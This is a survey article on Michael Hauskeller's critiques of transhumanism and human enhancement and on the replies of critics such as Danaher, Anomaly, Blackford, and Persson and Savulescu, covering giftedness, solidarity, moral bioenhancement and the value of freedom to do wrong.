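# Transhumanist and bioliberal criticisms of Michael Hauskeller, and his replies

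## Hauskeller's criticism of transhumanism and the people who answered it

Michael Hauskeller is a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, formerly at Exeter, and a persistent critic of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human capacities that are not diseased or impaired. Examples include a pill that sharpens a healthy student's memory and proposals to slow ageing, make people more altruistic or move their minds into computers. Some defenders of enhancement are transhumanists, who hold that we should use technology to overcome basic human limits, even if the result is no longer human. Hauskeller thinks their case rests on doubtful ideas about what is good for people and what human life is for. Several defenders of enhancement have answered him, some in reviews of his books and some in journals, where he replied to them.

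Most of the dispute concerns five of Hauskeller's works. In *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life* (2011), he defended the political philosopher Michael Sandel, who had argued that the urge to enhance ourselves makes us stop seeing our talents as gifts. The paper "My Brain, my Mind, and I" (2012) questions the assumptions behind mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the functional organisation of the brain. In the book *Better Humans?* (2013), Hauskeller asks what "better" could mean in talk of making better humans, and whether the standards that advocates of enhancement propose are convincing. *Sex and the Posthuman Condition* (2014) deals with transhumanist hopes for sex and is the most sarcastic of the five. *Mythologies of Transhumanism* (2016) contains his most general charge.

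### The argument of *Mythologies of Transhumanism*

In *Mythologies of Transhumanism*, Hauskeller (2016) holds that transhumanist arguments lose their force if the "narratives of meaning" around them are not believable. These narratives are stories about what human beings are by nature and about the better world that technology will bring.

He had already worked out much of the reasoning in *Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012), a paper for the *Hastings Center Report* that treats transhumanism as a form of utopianism, a theme the book takes up again. Any case for remaking human beings, he argues, has to assume that the remade beings will be much better off. Nobody can check this, because there are no posthumans (the transhumanist word for beings with capacities far beyond ours) and we know very little about what it would be like to be one. Hauskeller thinks that pictures of posthuman life, rather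 than evidence, make the assumption believable. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom invites readers to imagine their 170th birthday, in better health than ever, listening to music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. David Pearce, who wants to abolish all suffering by biological means, foresees a "naturalisation of heaven".

Hauskeller's main example of an older story with the same content as transhumanist writing is the Land of Cockaigne, a medieval fantasy in which food and drink fall from the sky, nobody gets sick or dies, and lovers need not marry. He finds effortless pleasure, lasting youth, and freedom from restraint in both. The Cockaigne story contains little about improving the intellect, which transhumanists prize, so for that he turns to the alchemists, who expected the Philosopher's Stone to bring wisdom and immortality as well as gold.

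Hauskeller thinks the resemblance matters because the pictures help transhumanists persuade people. He borrows from John Searle the idea of speech acts that aim to change the world rather than describe it, such as promises and orders. He reads transhumanist descriptions of the future as both a promise of a wonderful life and an order to support the research that will supposedly deliver it. The brighter the promise, the easier it becomes to accept the risks. The promise also makes the present look worse by comparison, so that a reader who had no complaint about Mozart begins to hear him as second-rate. And when Bostrom compares humans to children who have yet to grow up, enhancement starts to look inevitable, and asking whether we want it seems beside the point.

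Showing that an argument relies on a story does not show that its conclusion is false, and Hauskeller mostly respects this distinction. The paper concludes that the utopian content should lower the weight we give to transhumanist arguments, and he concedes that dreams of a better world have driven real progress, as well as real disasters in the twentieth century. He points out that Francis Bacon imagined resuscitating dead bodies and making new animals in the 1620s, long before anyone had the means, and infers that the ambition came first and the science followed. That may well be right as history, but it leaves open whether the ambition is a good one.

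Even the weaker conclusion, that we should trust these arguments less, must be justified case by case. Someone arguing for slowing ageing can cite frailty and failing memory, which people know at first hand, and doesn't need Bostrom's birthday story. The closer a proposal stays to lives people already lead, the more ordinary evidence there is about it and the less it depends on a story. Hauskeller's criticism is therefore strong against promises of indefinite life or unimaginable bliss, but rather weak against a modest memory drug.

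Stories also encourage opposition to transhumanism. Russell Blackford (2021) observes in *Destiny and Desire* that the uploaded minds and cyborgs of popular fiction since the 1980s often seem dystopian or at least troubling. A reader who discounts the transhumanist's Cockaigne ought to discount those images too. Hauskeller gave the other side some attention, since the table of contents on the bookseller Hugendubel's page for *Mythologies of Transhumanism* includes a chapter called "The Bioconservative Human".

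No defender of enhancement seems to have reviewed *Mythologies*. The known replies address Hauskeller's earlier books and papers, so the people he criticizes have tested his general thesis less than his more specific arguments.

### Transhumanists, bioliberals and bioconservatives

Hauskeller classifies people as transhumanists by what they advocate, regardless of what they call themselves. Levin (2024) adopts the same policy in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical* and credits him with it. The policy is sensible because several of the best-known advocates of radical change avoid the label. But it also lets Hauskeller group the British bioethicist John Harris, who argues that we have a moral duty to improve the species, with Pearce, who predicts the end of all suffering. A criticism of Pearce's prose does not necessarily apply to Harris's arguments.

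The wider term "bioliberal" is useful for the people who answered Hauskeller. Bioliberals hold that enhancement is permissible in principle and often good, but they need not be transhumanists. Bioconservatives hold that there are strong moral reasons against enhancement as such. In *What is Bioconservatism?*, Suuronen (2024) counts both the left-wing philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the more conservative Francis Fukuyama as bioconservatives, and separates two lines of thought within the group. Fukuyama defends a human nature on which he thinks human rights depend. Habermas, like Hannah Arendt before him, is more concerned with protecting the openness of human beings and the conditions that make an ethical life possible.

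It is unclear whether Hauskeller should be called a bioconservative. In a 2011 paper he remarked that opponents use "bio-conservatives" as a term of derision, but in the same paper he defended Sandel, whom most lists of bioconservatives include. Jonny Anomaly, in a review of *Better Humans?*, places him outside religious conservatism and calls his perspective broadly secular humanist. But a bioconservative need not be religious, since Habermas makes no appeal to God either. A better reason to hesitate over the label is that most of Hauskeller's arguments attack the reasons people give for enhancement, and someone can think those reasons poor without thinking enhancement wrong. Andy Miah (2013), reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education*, noticed that its analysis often stops short of outright rejection. The defence of giftedness is the major exception, and when Hauskeller argues from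 it he does sound like a bioconservative.

The labels can also make the two sides seem to disagree more than they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025), most advocates and critics value human excellence and want to reduce suffering, and almost nobody objects to new medical tools for healing, but they disagree about the ideal.

### Agar between the camps

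The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar is hard to place in a two-camp picture of the debate. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) he argued that parents should be free to enhance their future children, provided the changes widened the children's range of life plans. Six years later he published *Humanity's End*, subtitled *Why We Should Reject Radical Enhancement*. In a 2010 review of the book, Jamie Bronstein notes that Agar now echoed Leon Kass and Fukuyama, whom he had attacked in *Liberal Eugenics*.

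Agar's position depends on a distinction between moderate and radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement improves important abilities to levels within or near what humans can now reach, while radical enhancement takes them far beyond. Agar's benchmarks, as Blackford reports them, are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Gene editing that made someone about as fast as today's elite athletes would be moderate. Blackford adds that people could disagree about whether a drug-assisted 100 metres in 9.2 seconds was radical, but would hardly disagree about a runner as fast as a cheetah.

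Agar accepts some moderate enhancements but rejects all radical ones. He rejects them because of what he calls species relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. Radically enhanced people might gain a great deal by their own standards and still lose much of what we have reason to care about. Agar can therefore consistently be a bioliberal about a modest boost to memory and an opponent of transhumanism.

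In *Reinventing Cockaigne*, Hauskeller criticises Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* as a striking case of utopian promises crowding out caution. Agar had written there that enhancement technologies offer benefits "of a magnitude comparable with the nearly infinite potential penalties" that opponents imagine. Hauskeller takes this to mean that enhanced life will be so good that any risk is worth taking. That overstates Agar's claim, which compares very large hopes with very large fears but does not say that the hopes justify any risk. Bronstein also found that the final chapter of *Liberal Eugenics* stressed the need for precautions and put the burden of proof on those who would re-engineer humanity. Hauskeller acknowledges in a note that Agar later embraced the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology's promoters must first show that the feared harms can be avoided. He complains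 that *Humanity's End*, where the change appears, does not explain it. He had reviewed that book in 2011, according to the Liverpool list.

Agar is not known to have replied in print or to have criticised Hauskeller by name, and the two appear to be on good terms. Hauskeller wrote the foreword to Agar's *Dialogues on Human Enhancement* (2024). The book stages a conversation between a transhumanist, a moderate and a bioconservative, and its publisher's summary presents all three positions as viable.

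### The critics

Those who did answer Hauskeller hold a range of views. Anomaly regards enhancement as continuous with the rest of medicine, where people weigh risks against rewards and choose the combination of traits they prefer. He thinks Hauskeller asks good questions but that his arguments are "almost entirely negative". Miah holds that we already enhance ourselves with laser eye surgery, fluoridated water and coffee, and he faults Hauskeller for writing as if we still had to decide whether to begin.

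John Danaher, who writes the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, is sympathetic to enhancement and often generous to its critics. In a series of posts beginning with *Can the Giftedness Argument be Salvaged?* (2013), he reconstructed Hauskeller's defence of Sandel. In one post, also published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called Sandel's argument problematic and said Hauskeller was probably its most capable defender. Danaher later co-edited the collection *Robot Sex* (2017), which includes a chapter by Hauskeller.

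Blackford, an Australian philosopher, sympathises with a future of radical enhancement but wants to approach it in small steps, because radically enhanced people might judge the results by values quite unlike ours. He thinks nothing in evolution forbids us to alter ourselves. He disagrees with Hauskeller about motives, and thinks *Sex and the Posthuman Condition* mistakes mild dissatisfaction with the human body for contempt.

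Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend moral bioenhancement, the use of biomedical means to strengthen dispositions such as altruism and a sense of justice. They argue that evolution fitted people to care about small groups, and that problems such as climate change may go unsolved unless we learn to care about strangers and people not yet born. Savulescu has also argued that parents should select the best children they can. Hauskeller replied to the pair in 2016 with "The Art of Misunderstanding Critics", whose title reflects its sharp tone. In the same year, however, *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, which Savulescu co-edited, included a chapter by Hauskeller close to one by Agar.

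Brian Earp, a philosopher and psychologist who has often written with Savulescu, argues that drugs that affect love and attachment could help some couples and help others to separate. Hauskeller responded to the case for such drugs in 2015. He and Earp published a joint review of a book by the bioethicist Erik Parens the next year, according to the Liverpool list.

Anders Sandberg, who wrote with Earp and Savulescu on love drugs, is a transhumanist in the full sense and has long studied brain emulation, the technical route to uploading. On his blog he defends transhumanists against the common charge of denying death, asking why this should count against them in a society that denies death anyway. Sarah Chan, a bioethicist at the University of Edinburgh, has defended genetic enhancement in several papers written with Harris. She is on the bioliberal side of the wider debate, but no direct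 exchange between her and Hauskeller is known.

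## Improvement, life as a gift, and transhumanist motives

### Better at something, or simply better

Early in *Better Humans?*, Hauskeller argues that there is no such thing as a better human being, only people who are better at particular things. Finn Janning, who reviewed the book for *Metapsychology* in 2014, picks out its example of a tennis player. She is a good tennis player because she wins most of her matches, even against strong opponents, but nobody would infer that she is a good human being. We can rank cars up to a point because people build them for a purpose, though some buyers want safety and others want low running costs. Nobody built human beings for a purpose, and Hauskeller thinks we are even less likely to agree on what a good one would be.

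He adds that strengthening one trait can weaken another. In his example, as Anomaly reports it, someone who took a drug to become more compassionate would notice more suffering and feel it more keenly, and might end up less cheerful. More self-control could have a drawback too, since some emotions are valuable partly because we do not control them.

Anomaly accepts most of this but denies that it counts against enhancement. A change with an unwanted side effect can still be better for someone overall. Some people would gain from stronger motivation, while others would do better to relax and enjoy what they have done. People would therefore have to weigh the gains against the losses, as they do with any medicine.

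That seems right for an adult choosing a drug for herself. She only needs a view on whether a stronger memory would make her own life better, not a theory of the good human being. And if more compassion means less cheerfulness, then people already give up some cheerfulness for the compassion they have, and nothing in Hauskeller's argument suggests that the present balance is the best one. His doubt has more force when one person chooses for another. Savulescu's view that parents should select the best children they can needs a standard for "best", and a child who does not exist yet has no preferences that could supply it.

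Miah, by contrast, thinks enhancement continues Western medicine's long effort to give people longer and healthier lives, and that society accepted the principle some time ago. He notes that laser surgery can leave people with better than perfect sight. He still calls Hauskeller's rejection of enhancement "compelling", and complains mainly that the book neglects the benefits. Miah's examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks that raising healthy capacities is wrong in itself, but they give little support to more ambitious proposals, because someone can accept coffee and laser surgery without accepting a life of 500 years.

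Hauskeller has separate arguments against very long lives, and Anomaly responds to two of them. One uses Immanuel Kant's test of universal law, which asks whether everyone could act on the principle behind an action. Hauskeller thinks that with scarce resources and a growing population, we could not all act on the principle of abolishing death if we can. Anomaly replies that a Kantian principle must include the purpose of the action and the relevant conditions, so everyone could adopt the principle of extending their lives provided resources are abundant enough. Anomaly is right about Kant, but his principle does not permit life extension when resources are scarce, which is the situation that worried Hauskeller. The remaining dispute is about how scarce resources would be.

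The other argument is that new experiences would eventually run out and leave us bored. Anomaly calls this a deep problem and leaves open whether we could also engineer ourselves to keep taking delight in things. He says many people would like the chance to try, and Hauskeller concedes that they could end their lives if they tired of them. Blackford is less worried. He cites the philosopher Richard Momeyer, who pointed out that some desires, such as those for food and sex, return however often we satisfy them.

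### The giftedness argument

Hauskeller's defence of giftedness offers a reason against enhancement even where the enhanced person clearly gains. Sandel had objected to "hyperagency", by which he meant an aspiration to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes. Danaher defines the word more exactly, as a state in which an agent can control and change nearly everything about itself, including its desires and beliefs.

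Danaher, in *Hyperagency and the Good Life* (2014), illustrates the idea with a thought experiment by the philosopher David Owens. A customer walks into a pharmacy of the future because she irrationally suspects her partner of cheating. The pharmacist offers her a drug that would restore her trust, another that would stop her minding infidelity, and a third that would remove her need for a serious relationship. A hyperagent would have that kind of choice about almost everything she felt or believed.

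In his 2011 paper, Hauskeller admits that Sandel's reasoning "doesn't sound like a conclusive argument at all" as it stands. Our talents are not wholly our own doing, but it does not follow that we should leave them alone. He therefore rebuilds the argument around what enhancing does to the people who pursue it. In premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Pursuing enhancement expresses and strengthens a drive to mastery, the urge to bring everything about ourselves under our control.
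2. As that drive grows, we appreciate our lives and abilities less as gifts.
3. Without this appreciation we lose gratitude, and with it the basis of solidarity.
4. We also come to value what we have only by comparison with something better.
5. A life that lacks solidarity, or lacks things we value for themselves, is a poorer human life.
6. Pursuing enhancement is therefore unwise.

Hauskeller's conclusion is about whether enhancing people is wise, not whether it is immoral or should be banned. His argument does not require anyone to become a hyperagent. The bioethicist Allen Buchanan had objected to Sandel that even extreme enhancement would leave much beyond our control, and so many occasions for a sense of giftedness. Hauskeller answers that the question is whether we would still be inclined to notice them. As Danaher explains in the second of his 2013 posts, believing that everything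 is up to us would weaken our sense of giftedness even if the belief were false.

Leon Kass, himself a bioconservative, thought the idea of giftedness unhelpful because nature also gives us smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease. Hauskeller replies that Kass confuses the given with the gifted. For Hauskeller, a gift has to be good, or at least seem good to the person who has it. Nobody can earn or demand it, and the recipient ought to look after it. A healthy body is a gift in this sense, but a tendency to disease, though also given, normally is not.

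This answers Kass, but it also narrows the argument. If only good things are gifts, respect for gifts gives us no reason to leave a bad memory or a violent temper as it is. Hauskeller allows for exceptions, such as the case of the actor Michael J. Fox, who called his Parkinson's disease a gift because it had directed him toward what is right and good. Danaher worries that people can talk themselves into seeing almost any misfortune this way, which would again blur the line between what is given and what is a gift.

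### Gratitude without a giver

Anomaly thinks no secular version of the argument can work. Natural selection does not give anybody anything, since it is only a process in which some combinations of genes leave more copies than others. Gratitude to the universe makes sense only if the universe, or God, created us on purpose and for our benefit, though the improbability of our existence may still inspire awe.

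Hauskeller uses "gratitude" in a wider sense, in which people are grateful for their health, their children or their sight, often without thanking anyone. He holds that this impersonal gratitude is more basic than gratitude to other people. Parents can teach a child to say "thank you", he argues, but the child will mean it only if she can already see that something good has come to her that need not have come. He also doubts that a community could exist whose members were grateful to each other but never for being alive. But he grants that people who were grateful to the universe but never to one another are probably impossible too. If neither kind of gratitude occurs without the other, that suggests the two are connected, but it does not show which is more basic.

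Danaher agrees with Hauskeller that gratitude doesn't need a giver, and this fits how people ordinarily use the word. But the point matters less than it seems to, because Anomaly has another objection that holds even if gratitude can be something like gladness at being alive and healthy. He says that being glad to be alive doesn't help us decide whether to improve our lives, either through education and exercise or by altering our genes.

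Hauskeller would say that gratitude is more than gladness because it includes a sense that we did not deserve the gift and should take care of it. But taking care of a gift can mean developing it. He himself says that we should cultivate what we have, and adds only that cultivating something differs from "overcoming it and leaving it behind". A musician who practises for hours every day is hardly ungrateful for her talent. If she took a drug that helped her concentrate, it would be hard to say why the practice was cultivation and the drug was not. Radical enhancement in Agar's sense does look like leaving something behind, but moderate enhancement mostly does not, so Hauskeller's own distinction seems to allow it.

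### Solidarity

Hauskeller argues for the link with solidarity by distinguishing gifts from purchases. A shopkeeper and a customer may thank each other, but neither feels very grateful and no particular bond forms between them. Gifts do create bonds, and people often repay them by giving to someone else. Parents give their children more than they will ever get back, and the children may pass some of it on to children of their own. Blood donors give to strangers, often because they feel they have received a great deal without deserving it. Someone who believed that everything she had was her own doing would have no reason for gratitude and, Hauskeller says, without gratitude she would have no reason to help others. He extends this idea to death, which he describes as making room for new people and so sharing the good of being alive.

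Danaher gives four replies in *Human Enhancement, Social Solidarity and the Distribution of Responsibility* (2015). First, he doubts that gratitude depends on gifts or that solidarity depends on gratitude. A collector of rare books may be very grateful to find a dealer willing to trade. Hauskeller partly anticipates this in a note about small shopkeepers who feel grateful to loyal customers, saying that the customers' loyalty works as a gift on top of the sale. But he has no such answer about solidarity, which could just as well come from empathy, sympathy or trust. People help strangers after an earthquake because they are moved by what they see, without first having to reflect on their own luck.

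Danaher next replies that researchers could try to enhance solidarity itself by looking for ways to strengthen gratitude or empathy. He mentions work on the hormone oxytocin, which he admits is contestable and at an early stage, and the more modest practice of keeping a gratitude diary. He answers the objection that gratitude from a nasal spray isn't authentic by saying that a person may sincerely want to be more grateful but have biases that get in the way. The spray would then bring her closer to the person she wants to be. This shows that enhancement and solidarity are compatible in principle, but not that people would choose drugs that make them more grateful over drugs that improve their exam results.

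He also warns against valuing solidarity too highly. If paying donors increased the supply of blood, the lives saved might matter more than the loss of the practice of giving it freely. Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher who had criticised Sandel along similar lines, suggested that enhancement would leave fewer people badly off and in need of help. Hauskeller objected that solidarity is an end in itself, and that without it we would be independent but very lonely. He may be right, but few people would refuse a cure so that others still had a reason to help the sick.

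Danaher's last reply addresses a more serious worry, which is about blame. If people could correct most of their failings with a drug, others might hold them responsible for not taking it, and sympathy would shrink. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Saskia Nagel, is a worker who loses concentration under stress. Nobody blames her now if she tried her best, but they might if she had refused modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake and alert. Danaher thinks institutions could share the burden. In the 2014 paper he suggests that if we expected pilots to take such drugs, other institutions could have to supply them and remind the pilots to take them. He had observed in the 2013 post that we do not usually blame disabled people for not using every available technology, and that equality laws shift some of the burden onto others. Both points show that a decent society could avoid the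 harm, but not that ours would, and Danaher concedes that some ideal form of solidarity might still suffer.

### Mozart, Muzak and the drive to mastery

The other supposed harm is that we will stop valuing things for themselves. Hauskeller takes his slogan from Voltaire, who approved of the saying that the better is the enemy of the good. A good thing starts to look worse once we compare it with an imagined better one. He sees this happening in Bostrom's remark about Mozart and Muzak. If Mozart is good only until something better comes along, the same will be true of whatever posthumans listen to. There would always be something better to want, so we would have no good reason to exchange our condition for theirs.

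However, Bostrom claims that better music is possible, not that Mozart's music is good only by comparison. A person who comes to love Bach may still love the folk songs she grew up with. Bostrom's epigraph gives Hauskeller more support. In it, Bishop Berkeley says that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would return to this world with loathing.

Janning accuses Hauskeller of inconsistency about value. Hauskeller asks in *Better Humans?* in what sense reading Proust is better than reading Tom Clancy, and later insists that Mozart's greatness is not merely comparative. These remarks are compatible, since two things can each be good in themselves even if we cannot rank them. But Hauskeller also says that winning athletic competitions has no more point than a hamster's decision to become the fastest runner on the wheel. This is hard to reconcile with his defence of Sandel, who introduced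 giftedness through our admiration for gifted athletes.

In his third post on the argument, Danaher suggested that posthumans could still value things for their own sake, but would trade one set of intrinsic goods for another, which might be worth doing if the new set were better. He acknowledged that this could miss the point, because Hauskeller objects to the attitude of people who pursue enhancement, and they might remain dissatisfied whatever they became.

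Danaher therefore addresses that attitude in the 2014 paper. He accepts that techno-utopians might become listless and dissatisfied, but sees no reason to expect this of everyone else. He then argues that enhancement could make lives more meaningful. Weakness of will and poor concentration keep people from doing good, making art or discovering things, and drugs might help with both. He answers the objection that easier achievements mean less by arguing that Bill Gates would not make his life more meaningful by losing his fortune and earning it back before giving it away.

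This is a good answer to anyone who thinks enhancement must empty life of meaning, but it only partly answers Hauskeller. Danaher himself says Hauskeller's argument fits the view that a meaningful life needs both worthwhile projects and fulfilment in them. On that view, someone who achieved more but enjoyed it less would not clearly be better off. Danaher ends by saying that he and Hauskeller are both "guilty of armchair psychologising", and that this is enough to defuse the objection, which is true if the burden of proof lies with the critic.

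Kamm also objected that people can want enhancement without wanting mastery. A researcher may just want to help people remember things, and even a bad motive would not make the result impermissible. Hauskeller replied that people's motives hardly matter, because the drive to mastery can take hold of someone who never set out to pursue it. He is concerned about a habit of mind that spreads through a whole culture. Danaher was unsure about this reply in 2013, and a year later he said it bordered on self-contradiction, because Hauskeller predicts dissatisfaction, which only individuals can feel, and so cannot treat their attitudes as irrelevant.

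Danaher seems to be wrong here. Hauskeller says that people's motives for seeking enhancement don't matter, but he can still hold that the attitudes they end up with do. Someone can join a social network to keep in touch with her cousins and find a year later that she compares her life with everyone else's, though she never wanted to. But on this reading, Hauskeller's claim is a prediction about how using enhancements affects people, and he offers no evidence for it. Miah's examples provide a rough test. Many people drink coffee to be more alert or have had laser eye surgery, and they don't seem less able than others to enjoy what they have. Hauskeller does not seem to have replied to Danaher in print.

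### The charge of contempt

Hauskeller told Kamm that motives hardly matter, but he says a good deal about them in *Sex and the Posthuman Condition*, where he repeatedly finds "contempt for the body" in transhumanist writing. Blackford attributes much of this apparent contempt to mild dissatisfaction, but concedes that some of the passages Hauskeller cites sound contemptuous.

Blackford also objects to how Hauskeller treats his opponents' words. Hauskeller reduces a paragraph by Stefan Sorgner and Jaime de Val to an obscene instruction to have sex with anyone and anything, including machines and animals, and to reject family and community. Blackford finds this entertaining but useless for mutual understanding. Later, after suggesting that the Marquis de Sade hated the whole human race, Hauskeller writes that he is "not entirely sure" the same isn't true of transhumanism as a philosophy. Blackford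 fairly complains that this conveys an outrageous charge without committing Hauskeller to it. His complaint that the same passage insinuates widespread misogyny is less fair, because Hauskeller writes there that he does not believe most transhumanists are misogynists, though he adds that men dominate the movement.

Blackford offers LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer, who defended some genetic enhancement in a 1997 book, as a counterexample. They were openly dissatisfied with violent aggression, disease and certain moral failings, but it is hard to see this as hatred, since they hoped only to moderate aggression, not to make anyone perfect. Blackford suggests that wanting to change ourselves may be part of human nature.

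Blackford mentions Hauskeller once more in the article, when he discusses Ted Chu, who wants humanity to create "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward without us. Blackford imagines Hauskeller reading Chu's manifesto as an expression of hatred, contempt or shame. Blackford himself rejects the manifesto for a different reason. He asks why anyone should adopt a goal that serves none of their existing values, an objection that applies whatever Chu feels about human beings. It is unclear whether Hauskeller answered Blackford, or the reviews by Anomaly and Miah.

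Even if some transhumanists do despise the body, their proposals could still be good ones. A drug that slows ageing would help people just as much if a misanthrope invented it as if a philanthropist did. Motives matter more when we have to rely on someone's judgement. Nobody knows from experience what life without a human body would be like, and a writer who finds bodies disgusting is a poor judge of what we would lose. This is a reason to discount that writer's assurances, and it fits Hauskeller's later thesis in *Mythologies* that transhumanist arguments depend on stories about a better world. But the criticism requires evidence about the particular writer, and it doesn't apply to people like Walters and Palmer.

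Hauskeller's answer to Kamm limits the charge further. If the motives of people who promote enhancement are largely irrelevant, their contempt should be too. He could say that he suspects hatred in the philosophy and not in the individuals who hold it, but he would then have to find it in what transhumanists claim. The claim that we would be better off without frailty or aggression does not imply that human beings are worthless.

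## Changing morality and love with drugs

### The case for moral bioenhancement and Hauskeller's first objections

In *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2014) argue that our narrow, evolved sympathies have become dangerous because modern technology lets societies of millions wreck their own climate and may let a few people kill on an enormous scale. They want our morality to catch up with this technology before civilisation collapses, through moral education and through biomedical means, if any turn out to work.

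In *Better Humans?*, Hauskeller doubts that strengthening a disposition would make people act rightly, because what is right depends on the situation and on the moral theory used to judge it. Extra compassion might improve a nurse but mislead a juror, and a utilitarian and a Kantian would not always agree about when it had misled her. The treatments might also have mixed effects. Anomaly cites a finding that people exposed to the hormone oxytocin made more generous offers when dividing money with someone else, but also accepted lower ones. If only some people took such a drug, stingy people could exploit them and cooperation could break down. This risk is as much a reason to treat everybody as to treat nobody, which raises the question of who would decide.

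Hauskeller's other objection is that engineered people would be "mere puppets hanging from strings", and the people holding the strings would have decided what counts as evil. Anomaly finds this provocative but implausible, because our biochemistry has already "engineered" us to have certain moral dispositions. He thinks it strange to suppose that deliberately changing what evolution gave us would make us less able to act as we wish.

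Hauskeller answers this in his 2013 essay "The 'Little Alex' Problem", which Danaher quotes in his blog post *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2016). Hauskeller says that perhaps we never controlled our feelings and thoughts, but moral enhancement would mean "that others have gained control over them". Unlike evolution, a government can have plans for people, so a woman whose government gave her a mild temper has reason to ask why it did so. Anomaly's reply therefore works against the idea that altered people could not act on their own wishes, but it doesn't answer the complaint that others would have power over them.

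### Strengthening reasons or fixing behaviour

Persson and Savulescu reply that they want to strengthen people's moral reasons, not dictate their acts. A treated person would feel the suffering of strangers more keenly but would still have to decide what to do about it. They also deny that the freedom to do evil has any value in itself. In a 2012 paper they imagined a "God Machine" that would monitor everyone's thoughts and change the intentions of anyone about to do something gravely wrong. Such a machine would dictate behaviour, but they use it as a thought experiment about the value of freedom and do not propose it as a treatment.

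Hauskeller (2016), in *The Art of Misunderstanding Critics*, answers that a treatment can avert disaster only if it determines what people do, and then they are puppets after all. Vojin Rakić had proposed making moral enhancement voluntary to preserve our freedom. Hauskeller agrees with the sentiment, but he thinks it very unlikely that we would all accept a procedure designed to make us do what we are not willing to do now, and he is sure that it would not reach "the bad guys". He concludes that Persson and Savulescu's proposal can work only if it is compulsory.

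This leaves out treatments that make a disaster less likely without guaranteeing how anyone will behave. Speed limits prevent deaths even though many drivers break them. For climate change, a general shift could be enough. If a treatment raised support for a carbon tax from 45 to 55 per cent of voters, the tax might pass, though nobody could have predicted how a particular person would vote.

Terrorism is a harder case because one person can do all the damage. If 1,000 people were able to release a deadly virus and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them would is about 63 per cent. A treatment that halved each person's chance would reduce the overall risk to about 39 per cent, which is a large gain but still leaves a high risk. To bring the risk below 1 per cent, the treatment would have to make each person roughly a hundred times less likely to act,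 which would be close to the control Hauskeller fears. The calculation also depends on all 1,000 people taking the treatment, but those most likely to release a virus are probably also the most likely to refuse it.

Hauskeller is wrong that a treatment must determine behaviour to be of any use, but he is right that the lone attacker poses a problem. Persson and Savulescu could reasonably aim only to lower the risk, but this fits poorly with their warnings about the end of civilisation, which suggest that only near-certainty would be enough.

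Hauskeller next replies that Persson and Savulescu's list of moral defects presupposes a contested ethics. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they count among our shortcomings that we care much more about people close to us than about strangers, and that we feel more responsible for harm we cause than for harm we fail to prevent. A utilitarian may well regard both as biases, but many other philosophers think that parents ought to favour their own children and that killing is worse than letting die. A drug that weakened these attitudes would be a medical treatment based on a disputed philosophical position. Persson and Savulescu could avoid part of this problem by targeting only indifference to mass death, which almost every moral theory condemns. They would then need a drug precise enough to reduce that indifference without weakening parents' partiality towards their children.

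Hauskeller's evidence suggests that this would be difficult. He cites a 2010 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues in which raising serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, made people more averse to causing harm but also less insistent on fairness. They accepted more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer means giving up money to punish the proposer. Crockett and her colleagues explained both results by aversion to harm, since punishing someone harms them.

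Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen two dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice, but the drug seems to have strengthened something like altruism while weakening the sense of justice. A single experiment from 2010 cannot show that every treatment would do this. It does make Hauskeller's complaint about contested ethics more concrete, because someone would have to decide how much tolerance of unfairness to accept for a given gain in gentleness.

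### The Little Alex problem

Persson and Savulescu's claim that the freedom to do evil has no value in itself led to a separate dispute. Harris, who champions most other kinds of enhancement, had objected in 2011 that moral enhancement would take away our "freedom to fall". Hauskeller discussed the same worry using Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. After the narrator, Alex, a young man who enjoys extreme violence, is arrested, the authorities give him a drug that makes him feel sick and force him to watch violent films. On his release he still has violent urges, but nausea follows them so quickly that he cannot act on them. The prison chaplain doubts that this makes Alex good, since he no longer has a choice.

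Most people would agree that it is wrong to treat a prisoner this way. Hauskeller is interested in a stranger thought that the story encourages, that the good behaviour itself is worth less because of how the authorities produced it, and that Alex might even be better as a free thug. Anyone who accepts this, he suggests, is committed to ranking possible worlds in roughly the following order, from best to worst:

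1. People are free to do wrong but choose to do good.
2. People are free to do wrong and sometimes do it.
3. People always do good but are not free to do wrong.
4. People are not free and do wrong.

Ranking the second world above the third is controversial because the second contains victims and the third does not. Hauskeller (2017), in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, admits that this looks paradoxical but defends it. The later paper has six worlds instead of four because it separates sometimes doing good or bad from always doing so. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Hauskeller concedes there that he has no watertight argument for the order and that it depends on moral intuitions and weighing one value against another.

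Danaher noticed that theists have long needed the same ranking to explain why a good God would allow evil. They commonly answer that God could not give us moral freedom without the risk that we would misuse it. Some objections to this answer also apply to Hauskeller. Derk Pereboom and Stephen Maitzen point out that when a man murders ten people, we do not count it slightly in his favour that he did it freely. In 2016 Danaher took this to suggest that freedom adds value to good deeds but has no weight in bad ones.

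Danaher (2018) refines his view in a chapter with the same title as the post. He argues that moral freedom is an "axiological catalyst", meaning that it has no value alone but changes the value of other things, making a good deed better and a bad deed worse.

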